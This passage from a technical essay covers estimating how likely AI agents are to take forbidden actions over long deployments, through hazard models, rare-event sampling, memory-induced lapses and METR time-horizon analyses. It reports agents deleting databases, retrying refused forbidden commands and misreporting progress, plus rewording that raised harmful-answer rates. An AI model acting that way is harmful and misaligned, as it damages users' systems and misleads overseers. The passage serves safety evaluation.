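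Researchers have recently adapted these methods to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses a related technique, subset simulation, with sets that represent increasingly severe responses. It searches among prompts rather than restarting runs, so it needs no access to the model's internals. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) applies adaptive splitting to the model's internal activations and reports that this produces fewer estimates of zero than other methods do. An estimate of zero is especially dangerous because a reader can mistake it for evidence of safety.

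### Searching for failures

Another way to use a limited number of runs is to look for failures on purpose. An adversarial search adjusts the disturbances or inputs until the agent enters U. One well-known version, adaptive stress testing, looks for the most likely failure. According to *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), one of its first applications was to systems that keep aircraft apart, and researchers have since extended it to self-driving cars and language models.

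A failure found in this way shows that F(H) is above zero and gives engineers something to repair. It doesn't show how large F(H) is, because that depends on every route into U. For example, one robot might be able to hit a person through a million different sequences of events, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹, and another through only one sequence, with a probability of 10⁻⁸. A search for the most likely failure would make the second robot look ten times worse. But F(H) is 0.1% for the first and 0.000001% for the second, so the first is 100,000 times as likely to hit someone.

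A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that an optimiser may search among the wrong inputs or stop before it reaches the worst ones. It can also find failures too rare to matter in practice.

Generative models can produce many failures instead of one. *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (2024) and *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) use diffusion models, which turn random noise into realistic samples. The 2025 paper drew more than 1,000 failures for each of several traffic scenarios and compared them with failures from plain simulation. In one scenario, the cross-entropy method produced too many failures of a rare kind and too few of two others. The diffusion model is better suited to such complicated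 distributions.

A perfect sample of failures shows which kinds are common, but not how often the agent fails. Estimating that also requires the sampler's density. For any failing run, F(H) equals the run's original probability divided by its probability among failures alone. If the sampler can calculate this second probability, its samples can be used for importance sampling.

### Extrapolating to the scale of a deployment

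A company may test a language model on a thousand queries and then receive billions. Even if no test query produces a dangerous answer, some come closer than others. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate each query's elicitation probability p, the probability that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour, and study how the highest values grow with the number of queries.

They convert each p into a score,

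ψ = −log(−log p),

and rely on a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of queries with a score above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is large. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. A straight line through these two points means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

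| Number of queries | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected level of the highest p | 0.000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0022 | 0.017 | 0.065 |

The last three values are forecasts. If the second measurement were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, the forecast for a million queries would double to about 0.14.

In the main tests, Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 queries about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer. Of the forecasts, 72% were within one order of magnitude of the true value, as were 86% of those that used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to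 all the queries. If the 72% and the 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. Their method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, and the simpler one did so in 72%.

They also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour. This equals the probability of entry over a deployment if each query counts as a step and the answers are independent. With 1,000 test queries and deployments of up to 500,000 queries, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method. The forecasts extrapolate to more queries, not to longer runs, so they can't predict what an agent will do after a million steps if the tests stop at a thousand.

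The method assumes that the deployment queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ, and they note that people who want to misuse a model may adapt their queries to it. Even small changes in wording can greatly change the probability of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword each harmful request 25 times without trying to deceive the target model. For one request, the estimated probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer rose from about one in a million to 19% with rewording.

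Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were reliable. But they split the requests at random, so almost every original request had versions in both groups. This split satisfies the assumption by design, but a real deployment may bring requests unlike any in the test.

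## How memory and hidden state break the Markov assumption

Counting entries in full-length test runs works for any agent, with or without memory. Methods that avoid full-length runs, such as the backward recursion, the decay rate λ and safety critics with one-step targets, need the Markov property. They treat the recorded present state as everything that matters for the next step. For a learned agent this can be wrong for several reasons:

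- The policy receives observations, such as camera images, and the engineers may record nothing else. Two situations with the same image can carry very different risks.
- The policy has memory, which may be the internal variables of a recurrent network, the text in a language model's context window, or files the agent wrote earlier.
- The engineers have merged many situations under one coarse label, such as "editing a file".
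- The policy or the environment changes during deployment, for example through a software update.
- The agent acts on the number of steps it has left.

Merging states can make the hazard change over time even when each state's own hazard is constant. If the engineers gave states A and B of the three-state agent the single label "working", that label's hazard would rise from 0.0010 to 0.0029 over the first 20 steps.

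An agent whose behavior depends on how much time it has left causes a different kind of error. Suppose a robot has a hazard of one in 100 million per step, except in its last 1,000 steps, when it hurries to finish and the hazard is one in 10,000. In a deployment of 1,000 steps it hurries the whole time, and F(1,000), its probability of entering the prohibited region, is 9.5%. In a deployment of a million steps, F(1,000,000) is 10.4%. Extrapolating to a million steps would give nearly 100% from the short deployment and 1% from the first 1,000 steps of the long one.

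### A lapse that nobody sees

Suppose an agent has a hazard of 0.0001 per step while it works normally. At each step, it also has a 0.001 probability of a lapse, such as writing in its notes that the live database is a spare copy and relying on that note from then on. After the lapse, the hazard is 0.01. The engineers do not read the notes, so every step before the agent enters the prohibited region looks the same to them.

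| Step | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard | 0.00010 | 0.00019 | 0.00071 | 0.00109 | 0.00110 |

The hazard rises because a growing share of the surviving runs, eventually 10%, has had a lapse. If the engineers test the agent for 100 steps at a time, 95.5% of the tests end without an entry. Assuming that every later block of 100 steps is equally safe, they multiply:

| Steps | 100 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
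|---|---|---|---|
| Survival forecast from 100-step tests | 95.5% | 63% | 10% |
| True survival | 95.5% | 37% | 0.5% |

More tests of the same length would not correct the forecast, but they could reveal a problem, because about twice as many entries occur in the second 50 steps as in the first. In 1,000 tests, the engineers would expect about 15 entries in the first half and 30 in the second, which might make them suspicious. In 100 tests, they would expect one or two in the first half and three in the second, which would give them no reason for suspicion.

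Real agents have similar lapses. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,794 annotated runs of coding agents, in which the first error typically came early and its symptoms appeared much later. In one run that the paper follows in detail, an agent reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting for a reply. By the end, the agent had cloned nothing and had renamed an account without restoring it. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) explains that such mistakes persist because an agent stores a wrong assumption in an intermediate table, a partly edited file or a cached description of a database, and later steps reuse it as if it were correct.

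### What still holds without the Markov property

The chain rule still holds, and with the correct hazard for each of the 1,000 steps it gives the true survival probability of 37%. The error comes from using one hazard, or one transition table, for every step.

A memoryless model can even give the exact distribution over labels at each step if its transition table may change from step to step. Let q_t(i → j) be the share of runs with label i at step t that have label j at step t + 1. Multiplying the distribution over labels at step t by q_t gives the correct distribution at step t + 1, whatever the agent remembers. If U is absorbing and has its own label, the probability of that label after H steps is F(H).

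A similar result holds for policies. Suppose that the environment is Markov, the starting distribution is fixed, and the policy may use its entire history. Define a memoryless policy that chooses action a in state s at step t with probability

π*_t(a | s) = P(a_t = a | s_t = s),

where the right-hand side is the average over all histories that lead the original agent to s at step t. If both policies give every state the same probability at step t, they also give every pair of state and action the same probability. The next state depends only on that pair, so the policies agree at step t + 1 too. They agree at the start, and therefore at every step.

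*Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (2023) calls this the Derman–Strauch lemma, and *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice* (2022) takes it from a standard textbook by Puterman. *Acting in Delayed Environments with Non-Stationary Markov Policies* (2021) proves a version for agents whose actions take effect a fixed number of steps after they are chosen. Omidi, Begum and colleagues (2026) apply it to entry times in *Computing Optimal Non-stationary Policies for the Probabilistic Reach–Avoid Problems*. If U is absorbing, the agent is equally likely to be in U at any given step under either policy, so the two policies have the same F(H) for every H.

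This equivalence has limited use for forecasting. Suppose the lapse is entirely in the agent's memory, and the environment has only one safe state. The equivalent memoryless policy then takes the fatal action with a probability of 0.0001 at step 1, 0.0007 at step 100 and 0.0011 in the long run. In any single run, however, the probability is 0.0001 until the lapse and 0.01 afterwards. The policy's probabilities are averages that depend on the share of surviving runs that have lapsed, so tests of 100 steps don't reveal the average for step 1,000. The averages also depend on the agent's memory at the start. If the operators deploy agents that have already worked for 500 steps and kept their notes, the probability at the first step of deployment is 0.0011 instead of 0.0001.

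Omidi and colleagues show that the dependence on time can be essential. In their example (the numbers here are illustrative), an agent can either wait or make an attempt. An attempt has a 90% chance of leaving the agent where it is, an 8% chance of taking it to its goal and a 2% chance of taking it to U. If the agent makes an attempt with the same positive probability at every step, it eventually enters U in 20% of runs. If the operators tolerate at most a 16% chance of entering U, the only permitted policy with a fixed attempt probability is to wait forever, which never reaches the goal.

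An agent with memory can do better by choosing at random, before it starts, whether to make an attempt at every step (probability 80%) or always wait (20%). It then enters U in 16% of runs and reaches the goal in 64%. The equivalent memoryless policy makes an attempt with probability 80% at the start, but in runs that are still undecided this falls to 58% after ten steps and 2% after fifty. Engineers who measured the rate of attempts only at the start would forecast that 20% of runs eventually enter U, rather than 16%. Omidi and colleagues prove that the gap in the probability of reaching the goal, here 64 percentage points, can come arbitrarily close to 100.

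### Mistakes that make further mistakes more likely

A language model reads its own earlier outputs before it produces the next one, so its context window is a memory that grows throughout the run. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested whether mistakes in this memory cause new ones. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. Each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. The task needs no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best Qwen3 or Gemma3 model in this experiment, which had 32 billion parameters, made at least one mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

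To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model updated the previous total correctly, even if that total was wrong, so an old mistake did not automatically count again. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its initial value, which they attribute to context length. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

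Larger models handled long contexts better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. Their accuracy still fell as Sinha and colleagues added errors to that history. The exception was Qwen3 in thinking mode, where it writes out its reasoning before each answer. Its accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained thinking models to solve the task rather than continue the pattern, and the program deletes old reasoning from the context, so the model does a fresh calculation each turn. Asking the Gemma3 models to reason step by step did not stop earlier errors from reducing their accuracy.

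These are addition errors, not entries into a prohibited region, so they cannot be used to estimate the hazard of an action such as deleting a database. But they make a constant hazard harder to justify for an agent whose prohibited actions usually follow from ordinary mistakes. In a rougher check on more realistic tasks, Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three benchmarks and judged that about 20%, 33% and 48% of them resembled self-conditioning. They acknowledge that deciding which steps count as correct in such tasks is subjective.

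### Later evidence on rising and persistent errors

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, also find that an error at one step makes an error at the next more likely. They gave models puzzles that require rearranging a sequence. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, solved 78% of the 10-move puzzles and 34% of the 30-move puzzles. If its error rate per move were constant, it would have solved 47% of the 30-move puzzles. In their fitted formula, the error rate starts at about 2% and grows by 0.1 percentage points per move. Like the chain rule, their bound on the chance of an error-free run uses the error rate at each step given no earlier error, so it does not assume independence. However, they inferred the error rates from the share of puzzles solved, and the longer puzzles may also be harder in other ways.

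Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, measured hazards directly. Qwen3-8B, with thinking switched off, processed a list of 400 records in each of 20 runs. Its tasks included recognising records it had already seen. The hazard of a recognition mistake was 0.0019 per step before step 200 and 0.011 after it. Seven runs had contained such a mistake by step 200 and 19 by step 400, whereas a constant hazard would have predicted about 11 by step 400. A repetition on another machine gave nearly the same hazards.

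That rise in the hazard can occur without self-conditioning, because later steps of a task depend on more of the past. Repeats of a record from 150 or 300 steps earlier can appear only late in a run, and the model missed many of them. It also flagged new records as repeats 39 times after step 200 and once before then. When the original record was 5 or 40 steps back, the model missed no more repeats in the second half of the run than in the first.

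In another experiment, Serval tested whether the model could increase a counter by one at every step. The model made no mistakes in 8,000 steps. But when Serval changed one of the model's earlier outputs to make the counter 10 too high, the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. This is a lapse in the sense of the example above, because one event changes every later step. The counter also failed in all 20 runs when irrelevant text preceded each record, so an agent's risk may depend on unrelated material in its context.

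An old error can persist, or it can make new errors more likely. Tests on agents with tools mostly show the first effect. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) ran each task with and without a corrupted tool call, and the corruption raised the error rate from 52.4% to 74.5%. In runs where the corrupted call executed without an error message, 186 answers changed from right to wrong, and in 152 of these the agent's own inputs to the tool had been correct. In *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, errors of memory and state ranged from 52% of failures for GPT-5.4 to 69% for Kimi-K2.6. The largest group consisted of steps that were correct in themselves but used a wrong intermediate result. Either effect makes the hazard depend on an earlier event, so either can make a forecast inaccurate.

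*Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that agents built on small language models often become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. After a second failure of the same call, the effect grew by 3.33 units of log-probability, or a factor of about 28. An error message that quoted the failed call roughly doubled the probability of repeating it. This could matter a great deal for an agent that has just been refused a forbidden command, although a refused attempt is not itself an entry into U.

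Past mistakes do not always raise the risk. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined 613 pairs of errors in the same run. Agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, and from 76.0% when they had already recovered from an error of the same type. Some of that difference may come from frailty, since a run in which one error was easy to repair may be easier throughout. The direction of the effect has to be measured for each agent, and assuming that the hazard generally rises with time would be as unfounded as assuming that it stays constant.

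### What belongs to the agent's memory

The usual way to restore the Markov property is to include the memory in the state. This requires knowing what the memory contains, and the visible log may not show all of it. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a function that turns a text into a 128-bit code, through 196 tool calls. The model had to carry four numbers from each call to the next. On one company's servers, 34 runs produced a code, of which 21 were correct, and another 71 runs stopped or looped without producing one.

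The model succeeded far less often when the servers did not return its private reasoning to it at the next turn. Copying the same text into the visible part of the conversation did not help, and the model usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Two deployments with identical weights and apparently identical conversations could therefore have very different hazards. The study is small, and the people who ran it work for a company that sells related software, but the check is easy to repeat with any agent.

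This seems to conflict with the finding that Qwen3's thinking mode worked well with its earlier reasoning deleted. The tasks and models differ, and Sinha and colleagues note that Qwen3 learned in training to reason even when earlier reasoning is missing. An engineer cannot assume that more memory makes an agent either riskier or safer.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) studied robot policies that imitate experts whose actions depended on more than the current observation. A policy with a short memory can't tell which part of the plan the expert was following, and it often did better by carrying out several planned actions before observing again. With a longer memory, policies that responded to every new observation were the best or nearly so in four simulated benchmarks and two real tasks. The experiments measured success rather than prohibited entries, but they show that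 changing the length of the memory changes the closed-loop system, so a risk estimate for one length does not carry over to another.

### Putting the missing information into the model

If the memory is complete and its next value depends only on the current memory, observation and action, the environment's state and the memory together have the Markov property. Tracking both is practical when the memory is small. Omidi and colleagues build their best policies from two fixed policies and a marker that changes from 0 to 1 when the agent switches from one to the other. Adding this marker to the environment's state is enough to give the Markov property.

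Adding the memory to the state also restores the Markov property for a language model, but the resulting state is nearly useless for building a table. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50,000 possible contexts of 10,000 tokens. No context is likely to occur twice, so there are no repeat visits to count. Multilevel splitting can still use such a state, because the method only needs to save and copy the state. A safety critic can also take the memory as an input, but it must then generalise to contexts it has never seen.

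One can also shorten the memory by keeping only the most recent turns in the context. When Sinha and colleagues did this, the models made fewer mistakes as the window shrank. This works for a running total because the last answer contains everything the next step needs, but an agent that must remember an instruction from an hour ago would lose it. Asking the models to check their earlier answers helped less. It improved Gemma3's results at first but filled the context sooner, and it made almost no difference to the Qwen3 thinking models, which sometimes made mistakes while checking.

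Another option is to supply a correct summary at each step. When Serval put the true value of the corrupted counter before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count, typically after one step. But the reminder came from a program that had access to the true value. To correct an agent's beliefs about which database is the spare copy, the operators would need a reliable source outside the agent.

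When the important part of the state is hidden, one can replace it with a belief state, which is the probability of each hidden condition given everything observed so far. Bayes' rule updates the belief state after every observation, and the belief state has the Markov property if the model of the hidden conditions is right. In the lapse example, the probability that the agent has lapsed is 6% after 100 steps without an entry. Suppose a certain warning appears in the log at 20% of steps after a lapse and at 1% of steps before it. If the warning appears now, the probability of a lapse rises to 57%, and the hazard at the next step rises from 0.0007 to 0.0057.

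The calculation needs the rate of lapses, both hazards, and the frequency of the warning in each condition. Engineers can estimate these by fitting a hidden Markov model, a Markov chain whose states they do not observe directly, but only if the data contain enough lapses and entries. The model assigns zero probability to any kind of lapse it leaves out.

Higher-order models use the last few labels instead of only the current one. With 20 labels, a second-order model has 400 rows of transition probabilities and a fifth-order model has 3.2 million. Neither covers a lapse 100 steps ago, which is the average delay between lapse and entry in the example.

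Semi-Markov models let the transition probabilities depend on how long the agent has been in its current state. In the example, such a model would reproduce the rising hazard over the 100 steps the engineers tested, but it contains no information about later steps. If the engineers assume that the hazard stays at its last observed value of 0.0007, they forecast a survival probability of 50% at 1,000 steps and 3% at 5,000. These forecasts are better than 63% and 10%, but still too high, because the true hazard continues to rise.

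Drift needs a different remedy. If the operators know when the policy or the environment changed, they can estimate separate transition tables for the periods before and after the change, then multiply the survival probabilities for the two periods. They can't use tests from before a change to estimate the risk after it unless someone can argue that the change did not affect the risk.

### Testing whether a Markov model fits

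Recorded runs can show that a Markov model is wrong. *Does the Markov Decision Process Fit the Data* (2020) develops a statistical test of the Markov property for recorded sequences of decisions. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) presents TraceToChain, a program that builds a Markov chain from recorded runs of language-model agents and checks the chain.

The program describes each step of a trace by features such as the tool type, whether the step was a retry, and any error code. It groups similar steps into clusters, which become the states of the chain, and adds two absorbing states for success and failure. It then counts the transitions and adds one to every count, so no transition has zero probability. The chain's fundamental matrix gives the probability of eventual success.

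Before anyone uses the chain, it has to pass two checks. The order test compares it with a second-order chain, in which the next state depends on the last two. A second-order chain always fits at least as well, so the test charges for its extra parameters by means of the Akaike information criterion. It calculates

Δ = −2(ℓ_2 − ℓ_1) + 2(k_2 − k_1),

where ℓ_1 and ℓ_2 are the log-likelihoods of the two chains and k_1 and k_2 their numbers of parameters, and it accepts the first-order chain if Δ is positive. The timing test, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, compares the time to success in the successful traces with the times that the chain predicts.

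In simulations, the two checks together accepted all 30 sets of traces from first-order chains and rejected all 15 sets from second-order chains. The order test accounted for all 15 rejections. The timing test rejected none of these sets, so a good match in completion times is weak evidence that an agent has no relevant memory.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* also fitted the chain to 200 traces from each of seven simulated agents and compared its forecasts with 200 other traces from the same agent. The forecast probability of success by any given step was off by at most 5.3 percentage points. All of these traces came from true Markov chains with some noise added to the features, so the result confirms that the program can recover a Markov chain when there is one. It is still unknown whether real agents resemble Markov chains, and the paper leaves tests on raw benchmark traces to future work.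 If either check fails, it recommends splitting the data, choosing new features, or trying a semi-Markov or hidden Markov model.

Passing the checks is weak evidence that the model handles rare entries correctly. With five clusters, the second-order chain has 120 more parameters, so the order test selects it only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 120. Fitting noise typically raises it by about 60. If the traces contain ten entries into U, and knowing the previous state makes each of them 100 times as likely, those entries add only 10 × ln 100, or about 46. The total is then about 106, so the test will usually still accept the first-order chain.

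Adding one to every count is harmless for common transitions but not for transitions to failure. If a cluster occurs 1,000 times without a failure, the program still gives it a failure probability of about 0.001 per step. An agent that stayed in such clusters for 1,000 steps would have an estimated failure probability F(1000) of 63%, entirely because of the added counts.

The hidden lapse would also pass the order test. Every step before an entry has the same label, so the label before last adds no information. The timing test could detect the lapse if the engineers applied it to the times of entry, but TraceToChain applies it only to the times of success. A sample of 1,000 runs of 100 steps would contain about 45 entries, probably too few to reveal the rising hazard. A sample of 10,000 runs would contain about 450, enough to reject a constant hazard but not to measure the hazard at step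 1,000.

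## Telling changing risk from unequal risk across tasks and deployments

A hidden lapse raises an agent's hazard in the middle of a run. But the pooled hazard, calculated over all surviving runs, can fall even when each run's hazard stays constant, because some deployments are riskier than others from the start. The riskier ones tend to enter the prohibited region U early and drop out of the data, leaving the safer ones.

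Statisticians call the fixed, unobserved factor that makes one deployment riskier than another its frailty. *Frailty in primary care* credits Vaupel and colleagues with first using the word this way, in 1979, for a quantity that differs between people but stays constant for each person. A software agent's deployment might have high frailty because the customer's live database has almost the same name as the test copy.

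Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, use the example of released prisoners, who become less likely to reoffend the longer they have been free. If 80% of them have a constant hazard of 0.06 and the rest a constant hazard of 0.01, the pooled hazard falls from 0.05 to about 0.014 after 75 units of time, although no individual's hazard has changed. Proschan (2000), in *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, found the same effect in the air-conditioning systems of a fleet of jets. The failure rate seemed to fall in the pooled data but was constant for each aircraft.

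### One risky site in a hundred

Suppose a company deploys the same agent at many sites. Its hazard is one in a million per step at 99% of them and one in a thousand at the other 1%. These hazards never change, and nobody can tell the sites apart beforehand. Over 100,000 steps, the agent enters U with a probability of 9.5% at an ordinary site and almost 100% at a risky one. For a randomly chosen site,

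F(100,000) ≈ 0.99 × 0.095 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.10.

The average hazard at the start is about 0.000011 per step. Used as a constant, it gives an F(100,000) of 0.67. This calculation spreads the risk of the few dangerous sites over all the others, and keeps counting it long after the agents at the dangerous sites have entered U. The pooled hazard actually falls quickly:

| Step | 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
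|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled hazard per million steps | 11.0 | 4.7 | 2.4 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

If every site has a constant hazard, an estimate based on the average hazard across all sites at the start can overestimate F(H) but not underestimate it, because the average of e^(−hH) over different hazards h is never below e^(−hH) at the average h.

The result depends on how long each hazard lasts. Suppose the risk comes from the task instead of the site, and the agent starts a new, randomly chosen task every 1,000 steps. The shares and the hazards are the same as before, but no deployment stays safe by staying at an ordinary site:

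| How long the agent keeps the same hazard | F(100,000) |
|---|---|
| The whole deployment | 10% |
| 1,000 steps | 52% |
| One step | 67% |

In the first two cases, tests of 1,000 steps, each at a new site or on a new task, give the same probability of entering the prohibited region, F(1,000) = 0.73%. Extrapolating from these tests with a constant hazard gives 52% for the full deployment. That estimate is correct if the risk changes with every task, but it is five times too high if each site has its own fixed risk.

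### When the forecast is too low

The engineers make the opposite error if they measure the hazard only among survivors. If they start counting after 10,000 steps, they find a hazard of one in a million per step. This predicts an F(1,000) of 0.1% for a new deployment, about a seventh of the true value. The forecast for 100,000 steps is much closer, 9.5% instead of 10.4%, because ordinary sites account for most of the entries over that period.

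The tests may also include no risky sites. With 30 test sites, the chance of this is 74%. Even 10,000 runs at those sites would then give a precise estimate for ordinary sites only. If 10% of later customers had risky sites, F(100,000) would be 18.6%, about twice the forecast.

The pooled hazard can fall even while some individual hazards rise. Vaupel and Yashin describe devices whose failure rate first drops because a few "lemons" break early, then climbs as the others wear out. Someone who observes them only briefly sees a steady decline, although no device is getting safer. In the example with the sites, suppose that the hazard at ordinary sites starts at one in a million and rises by another one in a million every 10,000 steps. The pooled hazard still falls for about 4,500 steps. In 10,000 tests of 4,000 steps each, the engineers would expect 146 entries, compared with 138 if the hazard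 at ordinary sites stayed constant. Chance could easily produce that difference, but F(100,000) is 46% instead of 10%.

### A half-life for AI agents?

Researchers have recently debated whether an AI agent's hazard falls during a task. Their data record failures to complete a task, not entries into a prohibited region. An agent can fail by giving a wrong answer without doing anything forbidden, and it can delete a database while completing a task. The failure rates therefore do not estimate F(H), but anyone who extrapolates from recorded entries faces the same statistical problem of telling changing risk from unequal risk.

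The data come from METR, a research organisation that gives agents a set of mostly software-related tasks. METR rates each task by its human time, the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and runs the agents on most tasks several times. An agent's 50% time horizon is the human time of tasks that it completes in half of its attempts.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) proposes that an agent has a constant hazard of failure for each minute a task would take a human. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. One possible reason is that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any of them means failing the task. On this model, the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 times the length at which it succeeds 50% of the time. METR's estimates of these lengths for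 Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. In a footnote, he warned that some tasks may be harder per minute than others, and that averaging over them would make the hazard appear to fall.

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a Weibull curve,

S(t) = e^(−(t/s)^k),

where t is the human time, s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant for k = 1, falls for k below 1 and rises for k above 1. The estimated k was below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable ones, and about 0.37 for humans. Hamilton interpreted this as a sign that agents become less likely to fail as they progress. He also warned that human time and difficulty are so closely linked in these data that one can't fully separate them.

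The following month, Ord dropped the assumption of a constant hazard in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, because the Weibull shape parameter k was significantly below 1 for every model. For an agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks, a k of 0.6 instead of 1 raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4% to 9%. It also shortens the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time from 52 seconds to about three. METR's type of curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull curve, but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. Ord concludes that nobody knows how long a task an agent can complete with 99% reliability.

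A similar choice of k would matter even more for prohibited entries. If F(1,000) is 0.1%, then F(1,000,000) is 6% when k is 0.6, 63% when k is 1, and practically 100% when k is 1.5.

### Why the success curve cannot settle the question

METR gives an agent separate one-hour and eight-hour tasks, and it doesn't observe the eight-hour task after one hour. The success curve therefore compares different tasks. In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no such curve, however precisely measured, can show that the hazard falls within a task.

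The proof starts with METR's curve,

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. Take β = 1 and h = 60 minutes. The agent then succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 20% of four-hour tasks. With a constant hazard and the same 50% horizon, the last two figures would be 25% and 6%, so the agent seems to improve as it goes on. But exactly the same curve results if every task has its own constant hazard and these hazards follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1/60 per minute. Zhao shows that some mixture of constant hazards reproduces the curve for any β up to 1, and that the same is true of Weibull curves with a k of at most 1.

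Zhao then allows the hazard within each task to change. The probability that the agent succeeds at a particular task is

p = e^(−Z (t/s)^k),

where Z is the task's frailty and k now describes the hazard within a task. Any k at or above the value fitted to the whole curve can produce that curve, given a suitable spread of Z. Hamilton's estimates therefore set only a lower limit. A fitted shape of 0.6 is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Zhao also simulated tasks with constant hazards and very unequal difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the results gave a shape of 0.53.

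There is good evidence that METR's tasks are unequal in this way. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer tasks are 40 to 100 times shorter than for its original tasks. Even among the original tasks, human time is an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) find that the average difficulty for AI systems hardly changes as human time increases from 2 to 30 minutes, but rises with human time outside that range.

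Researchers disagree about how unequal the risk is across tasks. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, Moss (2026) estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon is about 21 minutes for tasks of typical difficulty, but only 0.8 minutes for a task chosen at random. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent systems. He suspected that Moss had counted errors in estimated human times as differences in difficulty.

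### What a second run adds

Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. If the agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and two runs are independent, both succeed with probability

p² = e^(−2Z (t/s)^k).

The probability of two successes equals the probability that a single run succeeds at a task of the same frailty that is 2^(1/k) times as long. Averaged over all tasks, the curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary success curve shifted by 1/k doublings of human time. The shift is exactly one doubling if the hazard is constant, larger if the hazard falls during a task, and smaller if it rises.

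Take a curve with a β of 0.8, and tasks at the 50% horizon:

| Hazard within each task | k | Single run succeeds | Both runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 0.8 | 50% | 33% |
| Constant | 1 | 50% | 36% |
| Rising | 2 | 50% | 43% |

The more often two runs of the same task agree, the more unequal the tasks must be. Greater inequality flattens the pooled curve, so the hazard within each task must rise more steeply to produce the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of METR's sets of repeated runs, either all runs succeeded or all failed. If runs were independent and success depended only on the agent and how long the task takes a human, that figure would have been about 60%.

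Zhao also proves, without assuming a Weibull curve, that if a task's average hazard up to time t never increases with t, the shift is at least one doubling at every task length. A shift clearly below one doubling is therefore evidence against a hazard that stays constant or falls throughout.

### The reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied this method to two overlapping data sets from METR, TH1.0 with 170 tasks and 41,629 runs, and TH1.1 with 228 tasks and 24,008 runs. Across more than 600 combinations of model and method, the 95% interval for the shift never lay entirely above one doubling. These combinations reuse the same runs many times, and Zhao describes the result as a failure to detect falling hazards rather than evidence against them.

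The results for the strongest models go further. This table shows how many of the models with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes had an interval entirely below one doubling, which points to a rising hazard:

| Runs and tasks included | TH1.0 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Only tasks of up to 240 minutes | 3 of 5 | 8 of 9 |
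| Only tasks with measured human times | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |
| Only tasks with estimated human times | – | 0 of 6 |

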